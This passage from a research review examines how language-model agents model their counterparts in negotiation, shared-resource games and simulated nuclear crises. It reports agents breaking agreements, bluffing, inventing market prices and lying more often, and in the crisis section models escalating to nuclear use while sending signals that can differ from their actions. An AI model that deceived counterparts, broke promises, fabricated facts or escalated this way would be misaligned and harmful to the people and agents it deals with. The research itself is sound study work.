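|---|---|---|
| Only the offers and responses | 0.558 | 0.201 |
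| Also the program's general rules | 0.610 | 0.165 |
| Also which variant of the rules applied | 0.608 | 0.141 |
| Also its urgency and stance | 0.636 | 0.145 |
| Also its reservation value | 0.967 | 0.182 |

By the last row, GPT-4o-mini's reported estimates of its counterpart's limit had almost no error, but it captured less than a fifth of the available gain. GPT-5 captured nearly all of it, so failing to use an accurate estimate is not a general problem with language models.

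GPT-5 had an easy opponent, though, because the program moves steadily towards its limit and becomes more willing to accept as the deadline approaches. Another language model can hold out for longer. The car sellers had a harder task because they bargained against a language model, had ten terms to settle and were given only a ranking of what the buyer wanted.

The car sellers' weakness may also be specific to that experiment. In TERMS-Bench, 12 of the 13 models got a larger share of the gain as sellers than as buyers when they reached a deal. If language models were generous simply because they were selling, they should have got a smaller share as sellers.

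### When the words make things worse

TERMS-Bench also compares programs whose messages reveal their stance with programs that bargain by the same rules but send noncommittal messages. All 13 models scored lower when the messages were informative, by between about 0.01 and 0.07. Removing the wording altogether raised Grok 4.20's score from 0.588 to 0.630 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 0.670 to 0.706, although the second rise could just about be chance.

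Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made them erratic. A counterpart that knew this could choose its words to take advantage, but even the program's most hostile variant follows rules that the researchers fixed in advance. The lower scores therefore show a weakness, but not how much an exploiter could gain from it.

Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the lost value by using an automatic method to rewrite GPT-5's prompt. Its score on unseen negotiations, which also gives credit for walking away when no deal is possible, rose from 0.674 to 0.776, closing 38% of the gap to a policy with full information. GPT-5 made fewer deals but got more from those it made. The new prompt gave it specific rules for how far from its limit to open and how quickly to concede over the remaining rounds, whereas the car template covered only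 the next trade. Training a model to infer preferences and predict replies can also narrow the gap.

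## Does knowing the other side's goals reduce conflict? A shared-resource game

The car negotiators could fail to agree, but neither could take what it wanted without the other's consent. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of language models play a game in which each agent can try to take what it wants. The two agents talk, then claim resources from a common supply at the same time, and both score zero if their combined claims exceed it. In some games, the researchers revealed each side's goals to the other. This reduced the number of clashes, but the agents broke their agreements about as often.

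### A round that ended in a clash

Each round has a supply of 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold, at prices of 1, 1.5 and 3 a unit. An agent has 18 to spend on at most two kinds of resource, and unspent money is worth nothing. It also has three private projects that turn resources into points, and it can run a project more than once. Each agent can send up to five messages before submitting its claims.

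In one round from the paper, A's best project takes 5 stone and 1 wood, while B's takes 1 stone and 5 wood. Each run earns 9 points. Either agent could earn 18 by running its project twice, but both would need 12 stone and 12 wood in total to do so.

| Plan | A claims | B claims | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each runs its best project twice | 10 stone, 2 wood | 2 stone, 10 wood | 0 | 0 |
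| Each runs its best project once | 5 stone, 1 wood | 1 stone, 5 wood | 9 | 9 |
| A switches project, B adds a second one | 4 wood, 1 gold | 7 stone, 5 wood | 7 | 12 |
| A runs its best project twice, B settles for gold | 10 stone, 2 wood | 5 gold | 18 | 1 |
| What the agents did | 8 stone, 2 wood | 2 stone, 10 wood | 0 | 0 |

B had proposed taking 2 stone and 8 wood and leaving A with 8 stone and 2 wood, which would have given them 9 points each. A accepted and claimed exactly its agreed share. But when B submitted its claim, it noticed that 10 wood would allow a second run and claimed all 10. Its private notes included roughly how much stone A had planned to take, but not the wood B had offered A.

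This round also shows how strict one of the paper's measures is. The highest possible total is 19, so an even split of 9 each, which totals 18, doesn't count as a jointly best outcome. One of the two ways to reach 19 leaves B with a single point, and the researchers had told the agents to maximise their own rewards. An agent can therefore understand its partner perfectly and still have good reason to reject a jointly best plan. The agents could have taken turns getting the larger share, but they rarely did. In games where the projects stayed the same, the higher-scoring agent changed from one round to the next only 16.3% of the time.

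### How often claims conflicted

Yao and colleagues ran 720 games of four rounds each, using every pairing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, including pairs of the same model. They varied the level of conflict, which they measured by dividing the best joint total by the sum of what each agent could earn with the whole supply. In the round above, this ratio is 19/36, or 0.53. The three levels were about 0.5, 0.8 and 1, where 1 means both agents can have their best result. They also varied whether one agent lost its memory between rounds and whether the projects changed.

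Claims exceeded the supply in 15.7% of all rounds. The rate was 24.7% under the strongest conflict and 6.9% when the agents' goals were fully compatible. It also varied by pairing, and under the strongest conflict Sonnet and GPT-5 mini clashed in 10.6% of rounds, while two copies of Qwen clashed in 38.8%. Poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain most of these clashes, because the researchers used only scenarios that each model had solved alone when it could see both sides' projects.

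Under the strongest conflict, two copies of the same model clashed in about 31% of rounds when they could exchange messages and about 78% when they couldn't. But messages let agents agree on a split as well as describe their projects, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the other side's goals.

### Revealing both sides' projects

To isolate that effect, Yao and colleagues listed both agents' projects in each agent's instructions before the talks began. They ran 120 games with Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and compared them with 120 games from the main experiment between the same models.

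| Measure | Projects private | Projects revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting claims, all rounds | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Conflicting claims, strongest conflict, stable partner | 11.2% | 3.8% |
| Conflicting claims, strongest conflict, partner's memory reset | 22.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of the best joint total earned | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Jointly best outcomes | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Incompatible beliefs about the situation | 37.5% | 1.0% |
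| Broken agreements | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Poor allocations repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |

The overall fall in conflicting claims was 20 fewer clashes in 480 rounds. This would be just over two standard errors if the rounds were independent, but rounds from the same game are related, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. The larger fall with a stable partner was from 9 clashes to 3 in 80 rounds, which could be chance.

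The agents' beliefs about each other improved much more than their behaviour. Incompatible beliefs almost disappeared, but about two thirds of the clashes remained. Knowing what a partner wants doesn't make an agent keep a promise, and the rate of broken agreements barely changed. (A language model identified the incompatible beliefs and broken agreements, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators on a sample of 40 rounds.)

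Revealing both agents' goals cleared up some confusion that was specific to this game. Both agents' projects had the same three names, and in one exchange each agent cited its own rules as proof that the other had described a project wrongly, when they were describing two different projects. Most negotiators would not have this problem, so revealing goals may help less elsewhere.

The rise in repeated allocations was measured on rounds where the agents had avoided a clash but could have earned more in total. Yao and colleagues think that full information led agents to settle on a plan early and stop negotiating. Repetition may also be one reason clashes fell, since a pair that keeps using a split that fits the supply won't clash. It is less clear that the repetition rate doubled, because each percentage is probably based on only a few dozen rounds. The main experiment was six times as large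 and had only 339 rounds of this kind.

Agents in the original games often chose to describe their projects, so they already knew something about each other, and the comparison is between partial and full knowledge. As in the car experiment, the agents got true information and nobody trained a partner to exploit it, so the comparison also provides little evidence about exploitability.

### Telling agents to think about the other side

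The paper's appendix includes a test closer to the perspective-taking instructions given to people. In 20 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the strongest conflict, the researchers told the agents to "actively reason about the other party's goals" and to use their conclusions in their strategy. Jointly best outcomes fell from 20.7% to 16.3%. Yao and colleagues suggest that the extra deliberation distracted agents from carrying out their own plans.

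However, the fall amounts to only three or four rounds in 80, which could easily be chance. The appendix gives no rate of conflicting claims for this test, so we can't tell whether the instruction made clashes more or less common. The comparison group also did some reasoning about the other side. All the agents had a private scratchpad, and the sample entry in their instructions read "They might want gold. I should bluff."

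Telling agents to share their project details and ask for their partner's seems to have worked better. Conflicting claims fell from 28.7% to 17.5%, and jointly best outcomes rose from 20.7% to 28.8%. These results also come from only 80 rounds, but asking has an obvious advantage over guessing, provided the partner answers honestly.

Language models can be bad at guessing what the other side wants. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 160 negotiations over job offers and supply contracts, each with five issues, including one on which both sides wanted the same outcome. The agents reached a deal 96.2% of the time, but 76.6% of the deals did not include that outcome. A deal picked at random from those acceptable to both sides would have missed it about as often.

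When Li and colleagues asked the agents what mattered most to their partner, the agents were right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. To see where these guesses came from, the researchers gave finished transcripts to a model that had not taken part in the talks, and changed only the priorities they assigned to it. The model identified a negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its own priorities matched that negotiator's and 51.6% of the time when they were reversed, so its guesses were based partly on its own priorities.

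Telling an agent to think harder about the other side may reinforce such an assumption instead of correcting it. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) also found that a theory-of-mind prompt lowered a small model's average utility in negotiation from 0.454 to 0.353. This result concerns the quality of the deals, though, not conflict between the parties.

### Clashes without hostility

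Conflicting claims show that two plans were incompatible, but not that either side meant harm. In another of Yao and colleagues' examples, one agent proposed taking 6 of the 10 stone and its partner locked in a claim for the other 4. The first agent then announced that it would take all 10, suggested that its partner use "the remaining stone", and wished it good luck. Both scored zero, but the first agent's private notes show that it thought its partner could still get what it needed.

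A language model that checked the transcripts found threatening language in only 2.4% of all rounds and 4.2% of rounds with a clash. Threatening language included ultimatums and other coercive pressure, such as an agent saying it would buy all 10 units of a resource unless its partner promised to take no more than 4. Neutral warnings that excessive claims would cancel the round did not count.

There is also little sign that one clash led to another. Both agents scored above zero in 83.3% of the rounds that followed a clash, so at most 16.7% of those rounds were also clashes, close to the overall rate of 15.7%. If agents had retaliated by grabbing more, clashes should have been more frequent in those rounds. The game therefore shows that knowing a partner's goals can prevent some clashes, but it provides little evidence about whether that knowledge would de-escalate a conflict already under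 way.

### Prompts for calmer conversations

Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints*, measured hostility more directly. Nonviolent communication is a method of handling conflict that emphasises feelings and needs and avoids blame. The researchers gave three small language models a prompt based on this method. The models advised simulated users who were angry with somebody else, such as a manager angry with an employee who had missed a deadline. After five turns, another language model judged whether the user had become more hostile, calmed down or stayed about the same.

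The simulated users had low, medium or high resistance to calming down. Averaged across the three assistants, the share of conversations in which the user escalated fell from 4.3% to 1.8% at low resistance, from 26.3% to 22.9% at medium and from 72.7% to 64.9% at high. A second judge also found a drop in escalation among the most resistant users. But each resistance level was a different language model, so the results may reflect other differences between the models.

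The scores can also overstate improvement. In one example that the judge rated as a significant improvement, the user still ends by asking how to make the employee "understand the consequences".

This experiment doesn't separate perspective-taking from politeness. Sun and colleagues prompted the assistant to acknowledge the user's feelings, ask clarifying questions, stay calm, avoid blame and be cautious about recommending confrontation. Any of these instructions could have reduced escalation. They also discouraged the assistant from guessing the absent person's motives, which is partly what an opponent model is for. To find out which part helped, they would have needed to test one prompt that only set the tone and another that only included an instruction to consider the user's point of view.

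Also, the assistant was an adviser with nothing of its own at stake, whereas a negotiator that acknowledges its counterpart's anger still has to decide whether to give way.

### Angry disputes that end in agreement

*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with people in a dispute where both sides have something at stake. A buyer claims to have received the wrong basketball jersey for a sick nephew, and the seller says the buyer misread the listing. They have already posted hostile reviews of each other and now argue over a refund, the reviews and apologies. The researchers analysed 248 conversations between people and, for each of four language models, 250 conversations between copies of that model.

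A classifier rated the anger in each message from 0 to 1. The averages below combine the ratings over whole conversations.

| Pair | Average anger | Ended with somebody walking away |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.29 | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.50 | 53% |

Claude expressed the most anger but never walked away, so hostile wording does not reliably predict that talks will break down. In one of its conversations, the two sides begin by accusing each other of posting false reviews, then agree to remove both reviews, with an apology from the seller. The anger score is also an imperfect measure of hostility. The buyer's opening message, which complained about the jersey and the seller's insults, scored 0.93 although it contained no threat.

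Kwon and colleagues also classified each statement by its purpose. They put threats and accusations in one category and references to either side's needs in another. The second category would include a seller saying it understood that the buyer wanted a refund because of the nephew. This separates hostility from visible perspective-taking better than an anger score does. But the researchers didn't vary how much the models considered the other side. They gave each model a personality drawn from the human participants' range, including how agreeable it was, so perspective-taking and politeness could vary together. The models are also well over a year old, and they differed too much from one another to assume that current models would behave the same way.

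*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) later used the same dispute to test mediators. People played the seller against a buyer run by GPT-4o, with an AI mediator, an inexperienced human mediator or none. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than the human ones. Both kinds of mediator could see what each side wanted, so the AI's advantage can't have come from knowing more about either side's goals. It may have come from using that information better, since the AI suggested trade-offs more often, or from calmer wording.

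### Predicting a partner and caring about it

Escalation is easiest to identify in games where agents can attack, as in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026). Language models choose each period whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends at the first attack. Allowing public messages reduced the share of games that ended in conflict to 42.5%. Some agents explained their attacks as precautions against being attacked first, so predicting a partner's next move can cause conflict as well as prevent it. However, comparing games with and without messages doesn't isolate the effect of agents modelling each other.

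Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, did separate the two things that an instruction to take someone's perspective may combine. Their simulated agents, which were not language models, played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent predicted what its partner would do, and a number λ between 0 and 1 set how much it cared about the partner's payoff:

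value of a move = (1 − λ) × own expected payoff + λ × partner's expected payoff

With the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, suppose an agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability q. If it considers only the current round, cooperating has the higher value when

λ > (1 + q) / 5

An agent with λ at 0 therefore defects regardless of what it predicts or how accurately. In the simulations, learning about the opponent without giving any weight to its payoff did not produce cooperation. When both agents gave enough weight to each other's payoffs, they cooperated for long periods.

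Caring also made an agent exploitable if its partner didn't care in return. At a λ of 0.5, an agent that looks only at the current round will cooperate even when it is certain that its partner will defect, in which case it scores 0 and the partner scores 5. Albarracin and colleagues found that agents that cared much more than their partners were systematically exploited.

Prediction mattered more when the agents looked further ahead. Planning over more rounds greatly increased cooperation with a partner that played tit-for-tat, because defecting now would hurt the agent in later rounds. When the agent expected little reciprocity, planning further ahead slightly reduced its cooperation.

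## Training a model to infer preferences and predict replies

Training can also teach language models to predict their counterparts. SocialRL, a method from Microsoft Research, trains Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to negotiate for a user. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* trains the model in two separate ways. In one, the model imitates negotiations in which a larger model, GPT-5.2, wrote down its guesses about the counterpart's preferences and next move. In the other, the model negotiates and is rewarded for good results, whether or not it reasons about the counterpart.

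The paper uses six tasks. In Deal or No Deal and a camping game called CaSiNo, two players divide items that they value differently. In Job Interview they negotiate five contract terms, in Craigslist and Marketplace they haggle over one price, and in Calendar the agent arranges a meeting with someone who prefers different times. All scores run from 0 to 1.

### Infer, act, anticipate

In the demonstrations, GPT-5.2 states what it believes about the counterpart ("infer"), chooses a move ("act"), and predicts the reply ("anticipate").

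Here is an invented turn from the camping game, where the players divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. A package is worth 5 points to a player that ranks that item first, 4 if second and 3 if third. The agent ranks food first, water second and firewood third. Its counterpart has complained about cold nights, refused every offer that didn't give it all the firewood, and readily offered to give up water.

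- Infer: the counterpart ranks firewood first and water last.
- Act: offer all the firewood and one package of water, and keep the rest.
- Anticipate: the counterpart will accept.

If the inference is right, this deal gives the agent 23 points and the counterpart 18. The agent could have kept all the water as well, which would have given it 27 points and the counterpart 15. Both offers fit the inferred ranking, so the agent can't choose between them from the ranking alone. The choice depends on whether the counterpart would accept 15 points or hold out for more.

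The researchers can check the inferred preferences against the counterpart's private ones, and the predicted reply against what the counterpart does next. If the model writes its prediction after its offer, the prediction can't change that offer. Learning to write predictions may still teach the model to choose offers whose effects it can foresee.

### Prompting for the steps and training on them

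The researchers tested the three steps on four of the tasks. They first prompted the untrained model to follow the steps, then trained one version on GPT-5.2's actions alone and another on the full traces, which included the beliefs and predictions. The training used only imitation, with no reward for results.

| Task | Untrained | Prompted for the steps | Trained on actions | Trained on full traces |
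|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 0.589 | 0.575 | 0.580 | 0.596 |
| CaSiNo | 0.454 | 0.391 | 0.492 | 0.512 |
| Craigslist | 0.295 | 0.225 | 0.445 | 0.552 |
| Job Interview | 0.476 | 0.221 | 0.482 | 0.522 |
| Average | 0.454 | 0.353 | 0.500 | 0.546 |

Prompting made the model worse in every task, and Job Interview accounts for most of the drop. Training on full traces worked better than training on actions alone in every task, and also when the researchers trained one model on all four tasks together (0.525 against 0.495 on average). But more than half of the average gain comes from Craigslist. The gains in Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo are 0.016 and 0.020. For comparison, repeated evaluations of a trained model elsewhere in the paper typically have a standard deviation of about 0.01.

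Training on full traces also gives the model more text to imitate and lets it reason for longer before it chooses a move. Comparing it with a version trained on equally long reasoning about something else, such as its own scores, would show whether the benefit came from thinking about the counterpart.

### Why predicted replies went with better deals

Before training, the model identified preferences with 61.8% accuracy but predicted the next reply with only about 54% accuracy. Training on full traces raised reply accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points, while preference accuracy reached only 63% to 71%. Checkpoints (saved versions of the trained model) that predicted replies better also tended to negotiate better, but preference accuracy had little relationship with negotiation results.

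The paper's explanation is that a negotiator has to know how the counterpart's preferences will affect its response to a particular offer. The car negotiations showed a similar gap between knowing preferences and using them. The explanation also fits the large gain in Craigslist, where a buyer already knows that the seller wants a higher price but has to work out whether the seller will accept a lower one.

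The correlation doesn't show that better prediction caused the better deals, and the paper doesn't report its size. Imitating GPT-5.2 could have improved prediction and bargaining separately, since the demonstrations contained both. Better bargaining could also have improved prediction, because the model predicts replies to its own offers. If it learns to make clearly acceptable offers, the replies become easier to predict.

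The weak relationship with preferences also doesn't show that inferring them is useless. Accuracy on preferences changed much less than accuracy on replies, so a correlation would have been harder to detect. To separate the two skills, the researchers could have trained one model on traces without the predictions and another on traces without the inferred preferences. A third model, trained on traces with the predictions shuffled between negotiations, would have shown whether the content of the predictions mattered.

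### Rewarding results

The second treatment was reinforcement learning, in which the model received one score at the end of each negotiation and training made the choices that led to high scores more likely. For Craigslist and Marketplace, the researchers first trained the model to imitate demonstrations, because it almost never tried low opening offers on its own. With a separate model trained for each of the six tasks, the average score rose from 0.389 to 0.619, level with GPT-5.1 but below GPT-5.5's 0.708.

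In one Craigslist negotiation, the seller listed an item at $275 and the buyer's private target was $209. The untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid $275, scoring 0. The trained buyer offered $150 and then $165, refused $250, and bought at $190, scoring 1. The table converts the paper's average offers to the same listing and target prices.

| Buyer | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
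| Untrained | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 |
| After imitation | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 |
| After imitation and reward for results | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 |

Training the buyer with rewards for its results made it open lower and concede more slowly than imitation alone had. It still raised its offer by about $99, compared with $27 for the untrained buyer, but its low opening offer left room for the increase.

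Most of the change in what the buyer revealed came from imitation. The untrained buyer mentioned its private target in 52.7% of its messages, and imitation cut this to 1.0%. Imitation also raised references to market prices from 3.7% of messages to 29.6%. The task supplied no market prices, so the buyer invented some of them. The reward used in later training depended only on the outcome, so it did not penalize inventing prices. Training with this reward made the buyer's language firmer, raising the use of "final offer" and similar phrases to between 13% and 23% of messages, depending on how the paper counts them.

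Marketplace shows a similar change, though the paper doesn't separate the two stages there. Before training, 62% of the buyer's opening messages revealed its reservation price or budget, and its first offer averaged 96% of the reservation price. After training, the disclosures almost disappeared and the first offer averaged 36% of the reservation price.

### Better scores and exploitability

The trained Marketplace buyer rarely states its reservation price, so it is probably safer against a seller that looks for a stated budget. But its opening offer may still reveal that price. If the buyer reliably opens at about 36% of its reservation price, a seller that has learned this can take a $36 offer as a sign that the buyer will pay up to $100. The paper reports only the average opening offer, so it is unclear how well this would work.

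Saying "final offer" has a similar weakness. It may persuade a seller that takes it literally, but a seller that has noticed the buyer sometimes raises its price afterwards can wait for a better one. None of the opponents in the experiment trained against the finished model, and the evaluations of its combined versions used only three opponents per task. The higher scores therefore show that the model bargains better against those opponents, not that it would hold up against one that adapts to it.

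Training could also increase a buyer's exploitability simply because a buyer that scores higher has more to lose. The untrained Marketplace buyer scored 0.174, so an exploiter could lower its score by at most 0.174. The trained buyer scored 0.838. If an exploiter lowered that to 0.5, the trained buyer's exploitability would be 0.338, more than the untrained buyer's maximum, yet it would still earn far more than the untrained buyer. An experimenter should therefore report the buyer's payoff against the exploiter as well as its loss.

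The researchers tested each trained model on the other five tasks, and the results suggest that much of what it learned was specific to one kind of bargaining. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, but training on Marketplace lowered the Job Interview score from 0.479 to 0.371. Opening low and holding firm helps when price is the only issue, but in a job negotiation the agent also has to find terms to trade.

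The paper counts refusals, failed talks, and firm and polite language, but not threats or retaliation, so it doesn't measure escalation. In the camping game, firm messages rose from 1% to 11% while polite ones rose from 16% to 59%, so firmness did not necessarily mean hostility.

In Deal or No Deal, failed talks fell from 4.5% after imitation to 0.5% after training for results. In Calendar they became more common, with 26% of games ending without a meeting, compared with 8% for a model trained only on Marketplace. The Calendar agent still did better overall because it accepted times that were worthless to its user far less often. Games that scored zero fell from 63% to 35%. A missing meeting also scores zero, so worthless times must have fallen from about 55% of games to 9%.

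### Training for both sides' goals

SocialRL rewards only the agent's own result. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced ToMAgent, which instead learns from conversations that go well for both sides. In one of the paper's scenarios, two friends are camping in the cold with one blanket, which one wants to keep and the other wants to share.

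At a point in the conversation, a language model writes two descriptions of what the friends may be thinking and feeling, and two possible messages for each description. The researchers simulate up to four more turns after each message, and another model scores from 0 to 10 how far each friend has achieved their goal. The researchers keep the pairs of description and message that average at least 9 across the two friends, or the best pair if none does. They then train the first model on these pairs.

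Prompting alone helped here, whereas it hurt in SocialRL. On a set of 14 difficult scenarios, asking Qwen2.5-7B to describe the mental states before speaking raised its average goal score from 5.26 to 5.86. Training raised it to 6.32, compared with 5.70 for a version trained only on messages. The two papers use different models, tasks and scoring, so it is hard to say why the effects of prompting differ. Loosely worded thoughts about a friend may be enough for a good conversation, while small mistakes may do more harm when negotiating a five-term contract.

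These scores come from conversations between two copies of the same agent. Hwang and colleagues also paired their 7-billion-parameter agent with untrained partners and reported the agent's goal score and the pair's average. The partner's score in the table is calculated from those two figures.

| Size of untrained partner | Prompted agent | Its partner | Trained agent | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
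| 3 billion parameters | 3.84 | 6.04 | 4.39 | 6.07 |
| 7 billion | 4.35 | 6.19 | 4.34 | 6.48 |
| 14 billion | 4.12 | 7.32 | 4.27 | 7.23 |
| 32 billion | 3.77 | 7.89 | 4.14 | 7.58 |

The partner achieved more of its goal than the agent did in every pairing, even when the partner was the smaller model. The researchers swapped the roles, so an easier role can't explain the gap. It looks like accommodation by the agent, which Hwang and colleagues list among the strategies that the trained agent used successfully. The gap was already there with prompting, so training didn't create it, but a training score that averages both sides' goals does little to reward an agent for closing it. No partner adapted to the agent, so these results don't measure exploitability.

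In ToMAgent, a judge model rated whether each conversation had helped or harmed the relationship between the parties, from −5 to 5. On the difficult scenarios, the rating for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.58 to 2.17 with prompting and 2.33 with full training, but only to 1.36 when the model trained on messages alone. Describing mental states therefore seems to have made the conversations friendlier. However, the rating isn't a count of hostile acts, and a conversation may go pleasantly because one side gives way.

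### A running record of the counterpart

A model can also get help with opponent modelling without training. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, gave 13 language models two private modules for negotiating cases from an MBA course. Before each message, a tracker updates a record of the offers and the counterpart's concessions and likely priorities, marking each priority as stated or hypothesised. A planner then uses this record to set a goal and suggest an offer.

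In one job negotiation, a recruiter offered a $40,000 signing bonus and then cut it to $25,000. The tracker recorded the earlier offer, the planner advised holding the recruiter to it, and the candidate asked for $40,000 again.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much value the models could create by having each model negotiate with a copy of itself over a consulting job. Six of the 13 models had significantly larger joint gains with the modules. Grok-3's joint gain rose from 85% to 96% of the maximum, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 80% to 90%. GPT-5's barely changed, from 96% to 97%, and Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at about 95%. Pairs of MBA students averaged 87% without the modules.

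Zhu and colleagues conclude that the modules help weaker models more than frontier ones. This is partly because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had little left to gain in this case. Claude Opus 4.5, also a leading model at the time, started low and so gained about as much as Grok-3. All these models are now several generations old, so current ones may need the modules even less.

The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from modelling the counterpart, because the researchers always used the tracker and planner together. The planner's instructions also included general bargaining advice, such as making an ambitious first offer and trading minor concessions for valuable ones. A planner without the tracker would have been the natural comparison.

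A model's share of the joint gain can also fall when the joint gain grows. When different models negotiated with each other, GPT-4.1 took 48% of the gain on average without the modules and 43% when every model had them. Its messages also contained lies more often (46%, up from 33%, according to a judge model), and more of its deals were worse than walking away (7.0%, up from 2.2%). Its opponents had the modules too, so its smaller share of the gain may mean only that they improved more.

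The planner could also lead a negotiator to reveal its own limits. In another job negotiation, it told the recruiter to offer a salary of $148,000 and disclose a maximum of $150,000. The recruiter put both figures in one message and asked which the candidate would accept, so the candidate had no reason to choose the lower one.

ASTRA, a negotiation agent from 2025, combines an explicit preference updater with reciprocal tactics. Reciprocity directly counters accommodation by making the agent's concessions depend on what it gets in return, but it works only if the preference updater can recognise sham concessions.

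### Inference or cues in the conversation

All these designs assume that a model's statements about its counterpart reflect what the counterpart wants. Li and colleagues' audit found that language models partly projected their own priorities onto others. They also tested how much the models' beliefs depended on wording by rewriting one side's messages in an assertive or an accommodating tone while keeping every offer the same. The model reading them identified that side's top priority 52.5% of the time when the tone was assertive and 47.2% when it was accommodating. Describing the negotiator as senior or junior made no difference to accuracy.

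Tone had less effect than the agent's own priorities on what the agent believed about its counterpart's top priority. This limits exploitability, because a counterpart can choose its tone but usually can't choose the agent's priorities. These results suggest that a counterpart could only slightly influence that belief by changing its tone alone. The audit didn't measure whether tone changed the agent's offers.

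Another test asked each negotiator what its partner believed about it. The negotiators predicted the partner's stated belief correctly 72.5% of the time, although that belief was right only about half the time. Suppose an agent talks mostly about salary but cares most about holiday. Its partner will probably guess that it cares most about salary, and the agent can predict that guess by rereading the conversation. This would count as success at order 2 theory of mind, but both agents may simply be responding to the same words.

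Taking part in the negotiation gave no advantage either. A model that only read the transcript identified a negotiator's top priority 53.8% of the time, slightly more often than the negotiator's own partner did, though the difference could be due to chance. The models' average stated confidence was almost the same when they were right (0.537) as when they were wrong (0.520), so an agent couldn't protect itself from mistakes by acting only on its more confident guesses.

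The same doubt applies to SocialRL's predictions. A model can learn that a certain kind of counterpart usually accepts after two refusals without inferring why. This order 0 prediction may be enough to bargain well as long as counterparts keep behaving that way. An experimenter could test for this by pairing the model with counterparts that write in the same style but follow different rules for accepting offers. A model that had learned only the old pattern would keep predicting acceptance after the second refusal, while one that was inferring each counterpart's limits should revise its predictions as the refusals continued.

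## Simulated nuclear crises between language models

An experimenter can also require a model to make a forecast every turn, rather than train it to do so. Payne (2026) did this in *AI Arms and Influence*, using simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, and some of their worst defeats came when they relied on a forecast that had worked until then. But every player made forecasts in every game, so we can't tell from this experiment whether forecasting made the crises more or less violent.

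### Reflect, forecast, decide

Each pair of rivals played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has more and better nuclear weapons, and Beta has the larger army. On every turn, each model goes through three steps:

1. It assesses the situation, including how far the rival's actions have matched its words.
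2. It forecasts the rival's next move and gives its confidence.
3. It chooses a public signal of what it will do and a private action, which need not match.

The text from each step feeds into the next. Both sides act simultaneously, and in Payne's detailed account of the procedure, each side sees the other's signal only after the turn is over, though another passage treats signals as a way to communicate within the turn. If the detailed account is right, a false signal can only change what the rival expects in later turns, because it arrives too late to mislead the rival about the current one.

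The models choose from a ladder of 30 actions, each with a number that they don't see. Complete surrender is −95, a return to the starting line is 0, comprehensive sanctions are 30, a full-scale conventional assault is 80, a limited nuclear strike is 450 and a nuclear attack on cities is 1000. When a model chooses an action at 125 or above, there is a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, in which the software moves the action up one to three steps. Only the side whose action was changed learns that it was an accident.

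### A reward for using more force

After each turn, the side that used more force gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of 5 wins the game. A player can therefore use its forecast of the rival's action to judge how much force it needs to gain territory. The instructions strengthened this link by requiring a model that acted below its forecast to explain why this was the best strategy, and one that matched or exceeded its forecast to explain why it accepted the risk.

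In an invented example, both sides begin with a full-scale conventional assault. Each turn, each side forecasts that the other will repeat its last action, and goes one step higher. They stay level, so neither gains any territory, but after seven turns both are using tactical nuclear weapons. Both sides know that they are choosing more force, whereas two agents that claim the same wood may simply have misunderstood each other.

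The same rule discourages concessions. No model chose any of the eight options below the starting line, which range from symbolic gestures of restraint to surrender. The lowest option they chose was the return to the starting line, which they used 45 times (6.9% of actions). When they de-escalated, they used less force but didn't give anything up. Some scenarios also warned that allies would desert a leader who backed down. The territory rule can't be the whole explanation, though, because the smallest concession is only 5 points below the starting line and would have lost them little extra territory.

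The table shows how often each model reached each level of force. Each model's percentages are based on 14 appearances, 12 against rival models and two from the game in which it played both sides.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
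| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond signalling. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* also reports a figure of 95%, but for games in which both sides made nuclear signals.

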